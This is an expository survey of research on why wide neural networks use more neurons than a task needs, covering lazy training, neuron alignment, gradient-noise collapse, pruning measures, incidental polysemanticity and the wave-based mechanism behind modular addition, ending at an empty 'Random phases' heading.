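Suppose a hundred neurons, each with one input weight and one output weight, together have to raise the output by 1, so each must contribute 0.01. If all the weights start at 10, with other neurons cancelling the large initial output, each weight only has to rise by about 0.0005. If they start at 0.01, each weight has to grow to about 0.1, ten times its starting value. With large starting weights, training can therefore reach a solution by changing every neuron very slightly, which researchers call lazy training. With small starting weights, the neurons have to change much more relative to where they started, and in networks with several inputs they also turn towards useful directions.

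*A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (Zhou, Ge and Jin, 2021) shows both outcomes for a student with 20 neurons and a teacher with three. The student neurons ended close to where they started in the lazy case, and gathered along the three teacher directions in the other case.

Woodworth and colleagues worked out what happens between these extremes in a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights. If the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 2, training from large starting weights reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, (0.4, 0.8). Training from very small starting weights approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 1). The first coefficient is zero in this fit because the second input can produce the same effect with a smaller coefficient.

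This preference for few parts depends on the parts being different. If the inputs are (1,1) instead, the weights (2,0), (0,2) and (1,1) all fit and have the same sum of absolute values. Training that starts from equal weights reaches (1,1), which uses both inputs.

The preference for few parts can matter a lot for accuracy. If the correct rule uses r of d inputs, the sparse fit needs a number of examples proportional to r log d, while the fit from large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. But reaching the sparse fit may require extremely small starting weights. In the two-weight version of the model, they must be exponentially small for the result to be close to the sparse fit, and training from such weights is slow because zero is a saddle point. With three or more weights per chain, moderately small starting weights are enough.

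Greater width also pushes a network towards lazy training. For a linear network with a hidden layer of width k, Woodworth and colleagues found that the relevant scale is √k times the typical size of the starting output. At the same starting output, a network a hundred times wider is therefore ten times further towards lazy training. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, the usual starting weights were at the edge of the lazy regime. An ordinary wide network may thus spread its solution across many neurons for two reasons. Its neurons may have moved too little to line up, and nothing makes the ones that do line up merge.

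### Surplus neurons that align

Zhou and colleagues proved that if the loss is below a certain threshold, gradient descent lowers it to zero and every student neuron, including those the task does not need, ends up pointing in the same direction as some teacher neuron. The threshold depends on the teacher but not on the width of the student. If the teacher has three neurons and the student has a thousand, each of the thousand lines up with one of the three.

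In this somewhat special setting, the neurons compute the absolute value of their weighted sum instead of a ReLU, and the student's output weights cannot be negative. These choices explain why no student neuron can remain unaligned. The function |w·x| has a crease where w·x = 0, and because no output weight is negative, one neuron's crease cannot cancel another's. A student that copies the teacher exactly can only have creases where the teacher has them, so each student neuron must have the same crease as a teacher neuron.

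Zhou and colleagues point out that a ReLU student can match the teacher perfectly and still contain neurons that point in different directions from the teacher's. Because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, reversing a neuron's input weights lowers its output by z, its weighted input. If a teacher has three neurons with output weights of 1 and input weight vectors that add up to zero, these changes cancel when all three neurons are reversed. The reversed network computes the same function, but its neurons need not match any of the teacher's.

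The theorem also does not show how the student gets below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues can guarantee this from random starting directions only if the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Alignment can also be slow. If a single student neuron is off by a small angle δ, the loss is proportional to δ². If two student neurons share one teacher neuron and are off by δ in opposite directions, their errors largely cancel and the loss is proportional to δ³. Student neurons that share a teacher neuron can therefore stay slightly different from one another while adding very little to the loss.

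With other activation functions, the neurons may not align at all. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, studied neurons that square their weighted sum. From almost any random start, a student at least as wide as the teacher learned to compute the teacher's function exactly. But its neurons could be mixtures of the teacher's, because

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

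Both sides compute the same function, although each neuron on the left responds to one input and each neuron on the right responds to both. With fixed output weights, as in this study, the energy of the input weights is also the same, 2 on each side. In this case, low energy does not limit the number of neurons or the number of directions. Someone who looked at the student's neurons one at a time would not recover the teacher's, even though the student had learned the task perfectly.

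### Surplus neurons that a penalty removes

Akiyama and Suzuki (2021), in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a wide ReLU student on a narrow teacher whose neurons were perpendicular to one another and had positive output weights, and they penalised the total strength, the sum of |a||w| over all neurons. They proved that, with enough examples and a small enough penalty, the best solution has exactly as many directions as the teacher has neurons, and that these are close to the teacher's directions. Gradient descent finds this solution if the student is wide enough and each neuron's step size depends on the size of its weights. They conclude that the trained network becomes "narrow" even though it started wide.

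This is true of the directions, because a neuron that points between two teacher neurons adds to the penalty without helping, so it disappears. But the theorem describes only the total strength in each direction, which could come from one neuron or ten. The penalty is also the same in both cases if the total strength is the same. Akiyama and Suzuki use the inequality from the start of this section to show that their penalty can stand in for the usual one on squared weights. The penalty therefore removes neurons that match no teacher neuron but does not remove duplicates.

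To remove duplicate neurons, a penalty must grow less than proportionally with a neuron's strength. For instance, if the penalty on each neuron is its strength to the power 2/3, one neuron of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while four neurons of strength 1/4 have a total penalty of about 1.59.

### Gradient noise

Energy and the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which comes from its random batches of examples, both put pressure on surplus neurons. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Collapse* that this noise can draw a network towards simpler states in which some neurons have vanished or become identical.

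Once training reaches such a state exactly, it cannot leave. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are zero too, provided the activation function gives 0 for an input of 0. Two identical neurons stay identical because their gradients are the same. Near such a state, the noise that could push the network away shrinks in proportion to the network's distance from that state.

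A simplified example shows why this kind of noise pulls neurons together. Suppose each batch multiplies the distance between two neurons by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The mean of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the average distance does not change. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.75, and ten of each reduce it to less than 6% of its starting value. A typical run therefore ends with the neurons almost identical, while rare runs with very large distances keep the average up.

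This attraction can overcome a loss that pushes the neurons apart. If the gradient also increases the distance by 10% at each step, the factors become 1.65 and 0.55. Their product is about 0.91, so the neurons still converge. If it increases the distance by 20%, the product is 1.08 and they separate. Chen and colleagues derived an exact condition for this attraction in one dimension, which compares the curvature of the loss with the growth of the noise, and a sufficient condition in many dimensions. Under both conditions, noise can hold a network at a saddle, so the network may not escape from a bad minimum even after extra neurons have turned that minimum into a saddle.

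To look for the effect in practice, Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, because ReLU has extra symmetries that complicate the analysis. In several layers, they found large clusters of neurons with nearly the same incoming weights. The neurons in each cluster also had nearly the same outgoing weights, so they contributed about equally to the next layer.

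They then counted the independent neurons in each layer, ignoring those with very small weights and counting each group of near-duplicates once. Higher learning rates, which make the noise stronger, usually left fewer independent neurons. Changing the batch size had no such simple effect. Training longer at a high learning rate also left fewer, and the network was more accurate once the rate was lowered. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the collapse improves accuracy. Their analysis supports this, because in linear networks noise stops the student from learning patterns too weak to be reliable. In the image classifiers, though, longer training could also have improved accuracy in other ways.

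Whether a surplus neuron vanishes or becomes a duplicate matters a great deal to someone looking for a small circuit, because a duplicate still contributes to the network's output and a vanished neuron does not. The count of independent neurons falls in both cases, so it does not measure how many neurons the network is using.

### When redundancy counts as simplicity

In the accounts from the previous section, simple functions dominate because many weight settings compute them. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, turns this idea into a measure of a particular trained network's complexity, the local learning coefficient λ. Near the trained weights, the settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings work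 almost equally well.

If a model has one weight w and a loss of w², any weight between −√ε and √ε keeps the loss within ε, so λ is 1/2. If a model has d weights that must each have an exact value, λ is d/2. But if a network has a hundred copies of one neuron and only their output weights can vary, the loss depends only on the sum of those weights. Only the sum has to be exact, so λ is again 1/2, whereas a hundred independent weights would give 50.

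If the input weights can vary too, those of the copies also have to stay close to each other, but this constraint is loose. In the earlier squaring-neuron example, tilting two equal copies in opposite directions by d added d²x₂² to the output. If the network already computes the right function, this raises the loss only in proportion to d⁴. With ε equal to 10⁻⁸, an ordinary weight can vary by about 10⁻⁴ and the tilt by about 10⁻². The tilt adds only 1/4 to the coefficient, half as much as an ordinary weight. Redundant neurons therefore add far less to the coefficient than their number of weights would suggest.

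The theory uses the coefficient in a quantity called free energy, which is unrelated to weight energy. For n examples it is approximately

F ≈ the smallest value, over regions of weight space, of [ n · L + λ · log n ]

where L is the average loss at the best point of a region and λ is the coefficient there. A region with a lower free energy is more probable given the data. Suppose one region has a coefficient 10 lower than another but a loss 0.05 higher. With 1,000 examples, its extra loss costs 50 and its lower coefficient saves about 69, so the simpler region wins. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 500 and about 92, and the more accurate region wins.

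This formula describes Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data. Gradient descent follows a single path, so experiments are needed to test whether the formula also predicts its behaviour. Lakkapragada (2025) ran several such experiments on small networks in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. He trained 500 networks to add two numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them first memorised their examples and later generalised, a delayed change known as grokking. He predicted that the change would come sooner when it lowered the free energy more. The results leaned that way, but the fit was poor. A similar test on 60 small networks that represent features in superposition was inconclusive, because the direction of the trend depended on how he detected the changes.

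His measurements of the coefficient itself were more successful. In a linear network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden neurons, transforming the hidden layer and undoing the transformation in the next layer leaves the output unchanged. Because of this redundancy, theory predicts a coefficient of about 100r − 0.5r². For r = 100, that is 5,000, half the 10,000 expected for 20,000 independent weights. The best fit to his measurements was 87.3r − 0.43r², which is reasonably close. For polynomials, the measured values were lower than the theory's basic prediction. Lakkapragada attributes this to the narrow range of inputs, on which different polynomials can be almost indistinguishable.

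In a footnote, he also mentions a comparison of two models on a task with sine waves. One was a wide ReLU network, which he expected to memorise, and the other was a compact linear model that used the waves themselves as inputs and generalised. The wide network had the lower coefficient. He gives no figures, so this is only a hint, but redundancy could produce such a result. By this measure, a network can be simpler than a compact model while using many more neurons.

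## 2021 to 2024: measuring how much of a network is in use

Copies of a neuron add no weight energy, so the theory of low-energy solutions doesn't predict how many neurons a trained network will use. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019; conference version 2021) counted the neurons that networks of different widths don't need, and found that the number of unneeded neurons usually grows faster than the width. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) found that the part a network needs also grows. What each paper counted explains how both findings can be true.

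### Three measures and a split neuron

Casper and colleagues switched off neurons at random and estimated how many they could remove before a fifth of the network's answers on test examples changed. They called these neurons prunable. They also recorded the activity of all the neurons in a layer and counted how many independent patterns account for 95% of its variation. Neurons beyond that number are redundant, because weighted sums of the others can nearly reproduce them. Schoots and colleagues instead deleted weights, smallest first and without retraining, until accuracy fell by 5%. The share of weights left is the network's effective density.

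These measures can give very different results when a neuron is split into copies. Suppose a network should answer yes when one neuron's value is 1 and no when it is 0, and any output above ½ counts as yes. We split the neuron into ten copies whose output weights add up to 1, and prune only those weights.

| Output weights of the copies | Distinct neurons | Chance that removing one random copy turns a yes into a no | Weights left after pruning the smallest first |
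|---|---|---|---|
| one of 1, nine of 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| ten of 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 6 |
| five of 1.2, five of −1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |

All three networks compute the same function. In the bottom row, the copies largely cancel out, so removing a weight of 1.2 changes the output from 1 to −0.2. Pruning by size deletes the weights of −1 first, which only raises the output, and the answer stays correct until a single weight is left. Casper and colleagues used large opposing weights like these to prove that neurons can be redundant without being prunable. A neuron with a unique pattern of activity can also be prunable, if its output weights are zero.

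Random removal can also greatly overstate how many neurons a task requires. If a network uses only ten of its thousand neurons for the task, removing a random half leaves all ten in place less than once in a thousand tries.

### Surplus neurons multiply with width

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and small networks on artificial data, at widths from a quarter to four times the default. In almost every case, doubling the width more than doubled the numbers of both prunable and redundant neurons.

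The paper's subtitle, "Wider Networks Are Not Really That Wide", goes further than its results, because the number of non-redundant neurons also grew with width, only more slowly. Suppose 10 of 100 neurons are redundant, and doubling the width raises this to 25 of 200. The number of redundant neurons has grown by a factor of 2.5, but the number of other neurons has still risen from 90 to 175.

Surplus neurons don't guarantee generalisation, because their number also grew in networks that had memorised random labels. Measures against memorising, including a penalty on large weights, changed this trend only modestly. The size of the starting weights had a clearer effect, and changed how much of the surplus was prunable and how much was redundant.

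Casper and colleagues also looked at whether extra width makes individual neurons harder to interpret. For each neuron, they generated an image that activates it strongly and used the image's smoothness as a rough measure of interpretability. Narrow and wide networks differed on this measure, but neither scored consistently better across layers.

### The weights in use grow too

Schoots and colleagues asked whether networks follow something like Parkinson's law, which says that work expands to fill the time available. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, varying the width from 0.1 to 5 times a default of two hidden layers with 300 and 100 neurons. They used no weight decay (a penalty on weight energy) and stopped every run at the same loss. Even the narrowest network, with 30 and 10 hidden neurons, reached this loss, so the wider ones were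 over-parameterised for the task.

After training, they deleted the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, measured accuracy, and repeated. If the task needed a core of fixed size, the effective density would fall in inverse proportion to the network's size. The last column gives the densities they calculated for a core that stays the same size as at the default width.

| Width | Weights | Effective density | Weights in use | Density with a constant core |
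|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 23,920 × 0.706 ≈ 17,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 125,600 × 0.507 ≈ 64,000 | 91.0% |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 266,200 × 0.433 ≈ 115,000 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 592,400 × 0.390 ≈ 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 1,931,000 × 0.322 ≈ 622,000 | 6.0% |

From the narrowest network to the widest, the total number of weights grew 81-fold and the number in use grew 37-fold. Even after pruning, the widest network had more weights than the next widest had before pruning.

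This fits with what Casper and colleagues found. The number of removable weights rose 186-fold, from about 7,000 to 1.3 million, which was faster than the network as a whole grew. But the core of weights that had to stay also became much larger, even though the task and the final loss stayed the same.

Schoots and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Adam and Adagrad, two variants of gradient descent that adapt the step size for each weight. They also trained a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. Networks five times the default width were too large for their hardware.

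| Network | Density at width 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Constant core at width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Adam | 77.8% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 36.4% | 11.0% |
| Convolutional, Adagrad | 55.8% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 29.5% | 7.5% |
| Residual | 55.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 54.4% | 26.4% |

The density of the residual network hardly changed. The Adam results are harder to interpret, because those networks differed in accuracy before pruning. Schoots and colleagues also cite pruning results that fit the pattern from three language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, though those models differ in more than width.

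### Three candidate explanations

Perhaps weights that start small stay small. Both initialisation schemes in these experiments draw weights uniformly from a range centred on zero, so deleting the smallest 40% of these initial weights removes only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the weight energy, whatever the network's width. If training changed the weights little, narrow and wide networks might be able to lose about the same share of their weights.

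To test this, Schoots and colleagues compared the smallest 40% of weights before and after training, expecting an overlap of 16% (0.4 × 0.4) by chance. In the first layer of the fully connected network, the overlap fell from 25.5% at the narrowest width to 3.1% at the widest. In the convolutional network trained with Adam, it was above 16% in every layer and almost 60% in some. They provisionally concluded that the starting weights may contribute to the convolutional network's density but can't explain the fully connected network's density.

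I would not put much weight on these figures.

Two sets that each hold 40% of the weights can share at most 40% of all the weights, so an overlap of almost 60% must be a share of something smaller. If it is a share of the 40% set, chance alone would produce an overlap of 40%, and the last two layers of the convolutional network fall below that. The 3.1% is also odd, because training usually changes each weight in a very wide network only slightly, so most small weights should stay small.

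Schoots and colleagues also found that the two starting schemes gave fairly similar densities, even though they use ranges of different sizes. They took this as evidence against the starting weights being the cause. But both schemes produce the same proportion of relatively small weights, so we would expect similar densities if the starting weights were the cause.

Another possibility is that wide networks learn different functions from narrow ones, and that these functions take more weights to implement. Schoots and colleagues recorded which validation images each network classified correctly, then plotted the networks so that those with similar records were close together. The widest fully connected networks formed a cluster, while the narrowest were scattered. The convolutional networks trained with Adam showed no clear pattern by width. Different functions may therefore be part of the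 explanation for fully connected networks, but those networks were all over 90% accurate, so their records could differ on relatively few images. The cluster also doesn't show that the function the widest networks share needs more weights.

The remaining suggestion is that wide networks have enough neurons for different ones to do different jobs. For this, Schoots and colleagues relied on experiments that Park published in 2022, using networks with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits. Increasing the layer from about 300 to 600 neurons made neurons more selective for particular digits under Adam and Adagrad, but had mixed effects under plain stochastic gradient descent, which Schoots and colleagues used for their own fully connected and residual networks. The suggestion might therefore help explain their convolutional results, but the evidence is indirect. For the residual network,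 they report no direct test of any of the three explanations.

### What pruning by size cannot show

Effective density gives only an upper limit on the share of weights a network needs. As Schoots and colleagues acknowledge, some small weights may be crucial and some large ones useless, so a better search could find a smaller set of weights that is sufficient.

Ranking weights by size is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output weights by ten doesn't change the network's function, but it can change which weights get deleted first. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different effective densities. If a network contains fifty identical copies of a neuron, pruning by size also doesn't reveal that they are copies.

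We can't work out how many neurons a network uses from the number of weights it needs. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained networks with 2 to 64 hidden neurons to tell two digits apart. Most of them lost little performance when he deleted 95% of their weights without retraining. In the three networks he checked for silent neurons, every neuron still responded to at least some images after this pruning. Kumar concludes that the solution uses few weights but is spread over all the neurons. That is plausible, but the network may not need every neuron that responds to an image.

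### Sharing by accident

Even in a wide network, a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that polysemanticity can also arise by chance when there are plenty of neurons.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on this work, describes the mechanism in a small network trained to reproduce its input. Each training input contains a single feature, and a penalty on hidden activity favours representing each feature with one neuron. This is usually the neuron that responds most strongly to the feature at the start. With m neurons, the probability that the same neuron initially responds most strongly to two given features is 1/m. If both features push that neuron in the same direction,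 they interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If they push it in opposite directions, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and the neuron can represent both.

With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions are harmless, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 and still 4 in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths matched the formula fairly well. Sharing becomes rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

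The result may depend heavily on the training data. A commenter on the report objected that two features never occur together in that data. If they did, their opposite effects on the shared neuron would cancel and the network would miss both, so separating them would reduce the training loss. One of the researchers replied that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, but agreed that the effect needed testing. The report also proposes splitting the shared neuron as a remedy, by duplicating it, halving the output weights, adding a little noise and training further, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

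A neuron with several meanings is therefore not in itself evidence that the network had too few neurons for its features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point and calls for a demonstration that more features can be recovered from a layer than it has neurons.

### When a few neurons take over

A wide network sometimes ends up relying on very few neurons. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of sparse parity, with three relevant inputs out of forty. To measure how many neurons were in use, they deleted whole neurons, smallest input weights first, as long as every predicted class stayed the same.

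While the networks were memorising, their predictions depended on a large part of the hidden layer. When the networks began to generalise, the number of neurons in use dropped by orders of magnitude, to 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 in the five runs. The weights of these neurons had grown rapidly while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero. On new examples, these neurons alone reproduced the full network's predictions, and the rest of the network did worse than before.

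Three binary inputs have eight combinations, so eight neurons can detect one each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six, and suspect that the trained networks use something similar. Yet four neurons are enough. If X is the sum of the three relevant inputs, each of which is 1 or −1, then

1 + 2 · relu(X − 1) − relu(X + 1) − relu(−X − 1)

equals −1, 1, −1 and 1 for X = −3, −1, 1 and 3, which is the parity in each case. (The constant 1 takes up a neuron because these networks have no output bias.) None of the five runs found this solution, so even here training used more neurons than the task needs.

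Merrill and colleagues attribute the sparsity to weight decay, which Schoots and colleagues did not use. Weight decay would shrink neurons used only for memorisation, but it creates no pressure to merge copies. Some weaker copies may also have been missed in the count, because deleting them does not necessarily change any predicted class.

Copies can also disappear because of how the weights are initialised. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses several student neurons that start with identical contributions and learn to match one teacher neuron. If they all divide their strength between input and output weights in the same way, their contributions stay equal throughout training. If one neuron has more of its strength in one set of weights and all the others have more in the other set, that one neuron learns the task and the contributions of the rest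 fade. The starting functions are identical in both cases, so the starting function alone doesn't determine whether copies survive.

### Telling copies from distinct work

Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, tried to distinguish copies from neurons that add information. They recorded whether each hidden neuron was positive or negative on each input, then searched for the subset of neurons that kept most of the information in these patterns. In a student network constructed with ten neurons, each an exact copy of one of two teacher neurons, the best pair contained one copy of each teacher neuron. With 25 copies of five teacher neurons, the best set of five also contained one copy of each.

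Trained students of the same sizes were very nearly copies, with an average mismatch of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the smallest selections that represented all the teacher neurons equally had 4 and 15 neurons instead of 2 and 5. Mele and colleagues explain that their measure detects whether neurons are statistically distinguishable, not whether they differ in function. Small differences left over from training can therefore make near-copies look distinct.

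Comparing weights can lead to the opposite mistake. In a student of 2,560 neurons, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a match in the weights for 9% of the teacher's neurons. A test based on activity suggested that the student represented another 7% without any matching neuron, presumably by combining several. That test is not very reliable, because the student's activity typically accounted for 62% of the variation in these additional neurons and 53% in neurons that it supposedly didn't represent.

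Even neurons that do distinct work may not all be necessary. Mele and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to distinguish two kinds of random signal, one smoother than the other. Half the neurons came to respond to a short stretch of the signal, and the other half to an alternating pattern across it. Either half could do the task alone, but only after the researchers readjusted the output bias. Without that adjustment, accuracy would have been close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a simple ablation test would have made both halves look necessary.

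## 2023: modular addition shows what the many neurons do

Researchers have worked out in detail what the many neurons of a wide network contribute on at least one task, modular addition. The task, written (a + b) mod p, is to add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and subtract p if the sum is p or more. With p = 59, 20 + 30 gives 50, but 40 + 30 gives 11. The network has one output for each possible answer c, and its answer is the c with the highest output.

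### The late jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) with 512 hidden ReLU neurons to add modulo p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon fitted every training pair, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

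After working out how the finished network added, Nanda and colleagues looked for the same mechanism earlier in training and found that it had grown gradually alongside the memorised examples. Test accuracy jumped after the general mechanism was in place, while weight decay was removing what the network had memorised. Without regularisation, the networks did not grok.

In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained the change by comparing the efficiency of the two mechanisms. For the same weight energy, the general mechanism produces larger scores, so weight decay favours it. Memorising takes more weight energy as the number of training pairs grows, so with few enough pairs it should be the more efficient mechanism. Barez and colleagues report that this account correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on a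 much smaller set of pairs. In "semi-grokking", the delayed jump reaches only partial accuracy.

### Adding with waves

The mechanism uses waves. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the input runs from 0 to p − 1. Nanda and colleagues found three steps:

1. Convert a and b into the cosine and sine of 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, for a few frequencies k. Each number becomes a point on a circle.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.
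3. Give each candidate c the score Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies.

At the right answer, every cosine is 1, even when the sum wraps around, because adding p to the sum only adds whole turns of the circle.

The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of waves at these frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Being able to replace the network's output with a formula is unusually strong evidence for a proposed mechanism.

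In principle, one frequency is enough to identify the right answer. With p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the two candidates next to it score cos(2π/59), or about 0.9943, so it leads by only about 0.0057. Every other single frequency gives the same lead, but over different candidates. With k = 4, the candidates with the closest scores are 15 away from the right answer, because 4 · 15 = 60, which is one more than a full turn of 59. A candidate that scores almost as high as the right answer at one frequency can therefore score much lower at another. The table adds up the scores for frequencies 1, 4 and 16.

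| Distance from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.911 | −0.133 | 1.772 |
| 4 | 0.911 | −0.133 | 0.862 | 1.639 |
| 15 | −0.027 | 0.994 | 0.911 | 1.878 |

No wrong candidate scores higher than those at distance 15, so the right answer leads by 3 − 1.878, or about 1.12. This is almost 200 times the lead from one frequency. The choice of frequencies matters, since 1, 2 and 3 together give a lead of only 0.079, because the neighbours of the right answer are close to it on all three circles.

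Using several frequencies gives the right answer a larger lead, so the network can use smaller weights. To put the right answer 10 points ahead, a network with one frequency has to multiply its wave by about 1,765, whereas one with frequencies 1, 4 and 16 has to multiply each wave by only about 9. Pearce and colleagues give this as the reason weight decay leads to several frequencies. Their trained network for p = 67 had 24 neurons and used the frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.

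### How many frequencies

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable lead grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, five randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the lead exceeds a tenth of the highest possible score when p = 59. Nine are enough for p = 5,900, and thirteen for p = 590,000. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also closely followed a logarithmic curve.

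A different analysis predicts that networks should use every frequency. Morwani and colleagues proved in 2023 that this gives the maximum margin, which is the largest possible worst-case lead over the wrong answers for a given size of weights. For p = 59, there are 29 different frequencies, because k and 59 − k give the same cosine. The cosines of any one frequency add up to −1 over the 58 wrong answers. If the strengths of the waves add up to 1, the average lead is therefore 59/58, or about 1.017, however the strength is divided. The smallest lead can't exceed this average, and it equals the average when all 29 frequencies have equal strength. With the same total strength, the frequencies 1, 4 and 16 give a smallest lead of 0.37. Going from one frequency to three multiplies the smallest lead by about 66, while going from three to all 29 multiplies it by only about 2.7.

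Morwani and colleagues' theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) points out that the theorem also requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 232 for p = 59. In the theorem, the size of the weights is the sum of the cubes of the neurons' lengths instead of the squares. Splitting a squaring neuron into copies leaves this sum unchanged, just as splitting a ReLU neuron leaves ordinary weight energy unchanged.

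According to McCracken and colleagues, the prediction holds for networks that have one hidden layer and a separate input for each number. These networks learn roughly p/2 frequencies. Networks that first learn a representation of each number, or that have a second hidden layer, use only a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the number of frequencies drops, and they leave open how many neurons each frequency needs.

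### How neurons share a frequency

Nanda and colleagues' network had about a hundred neurons for each of its five frequencies. The February 2026 paper *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains what each neuron adds to the others of the same frequency. Its main example is a network with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on all the pairs for p = 23. Each neuron's input weights followed a single wave, and so did its output weights. Neurons of the same frequency differed in phase, the point in the cycle at which the wave starts. Their phases were spread almost evenly around the circle, and their waves had similar strengths. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase.

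The algebra is simplest for neurons that square their input. Write ω for 2πk/p. A neuron with phase φ contributes this to the score of candidate c:

[cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)]² · cos(ωc + 2φ)

Trigonometric identities turn this into

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is the score the network needs, and is the same for every phase. The other two terms are errors that depend on the phase. If the phases are evenly spaced, the errors add up to zero while the correct terms accumulate. Pearce and colleagues prove this for five or more neurons. By the same algebra, three neurons are also enough, but four are not, because multiplying four evenly spaced phases by 4 makes them all coincide.

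The table shows three such neurons computing 10 + 20 with p = 59 and k = 1.

| Phase | Neuron's value | Candidate with its largest output weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.002 | 0 |
| 120° | 2.157 | 20 |
| 240° | 2.294 | 39 |

A neuron's output weights are fixed, so the last column is the same for every input and only the neuron's value changes. Here the second and third neurons are active, and their waves add up to a wave that peaks at 30, between 20 and 39. The score is 2.227 at 30 and 2.214 at 29 and 31. None of the three neurons has its largest output weight at the right answer, and without the third the network would answer 20. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* calls this a majority vote, although it works more like an average.

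These neurons are therefore not copies of one another. Three neurons with the same phase would make the same errors, and splitting them into more neurons with that phase would not help. Neurons with new phases can cancel errors that the existing ones leave. With ReLU in place of squaring, even neurons with equally spaced phases leave small errors, and larger sets generally leave smaller ones. Extra width thus improves the computation itself as well as the training.

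ReLU neurons work in nearly the same way because relu(z) = ½z + ½|z|. When the phases are evenly spread, the ½z parts cancel, leaving the ½|z| parts, which are the same for z and −z, as z² is. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tested this by replacing ReLU in the trained network without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z| or z², but fell to about 4% with z or z³, which change sign when z does.

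Even when the phases are perfectly spread, the factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2) weakens a frequency for some pairs. In the example with k = 1 and p = 59, it falls to about 0.0007 when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle. A second frequency helps because it is weak for different pairs. If the network uses all frequencies equally, the factor also produces two false peaks, at 2a and 2b (20 and 40 for 10 + 20), each half as high as the true one. These peaks don't change the answer, and larger weights can make the network's output as confident as necessary.

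### Random phases

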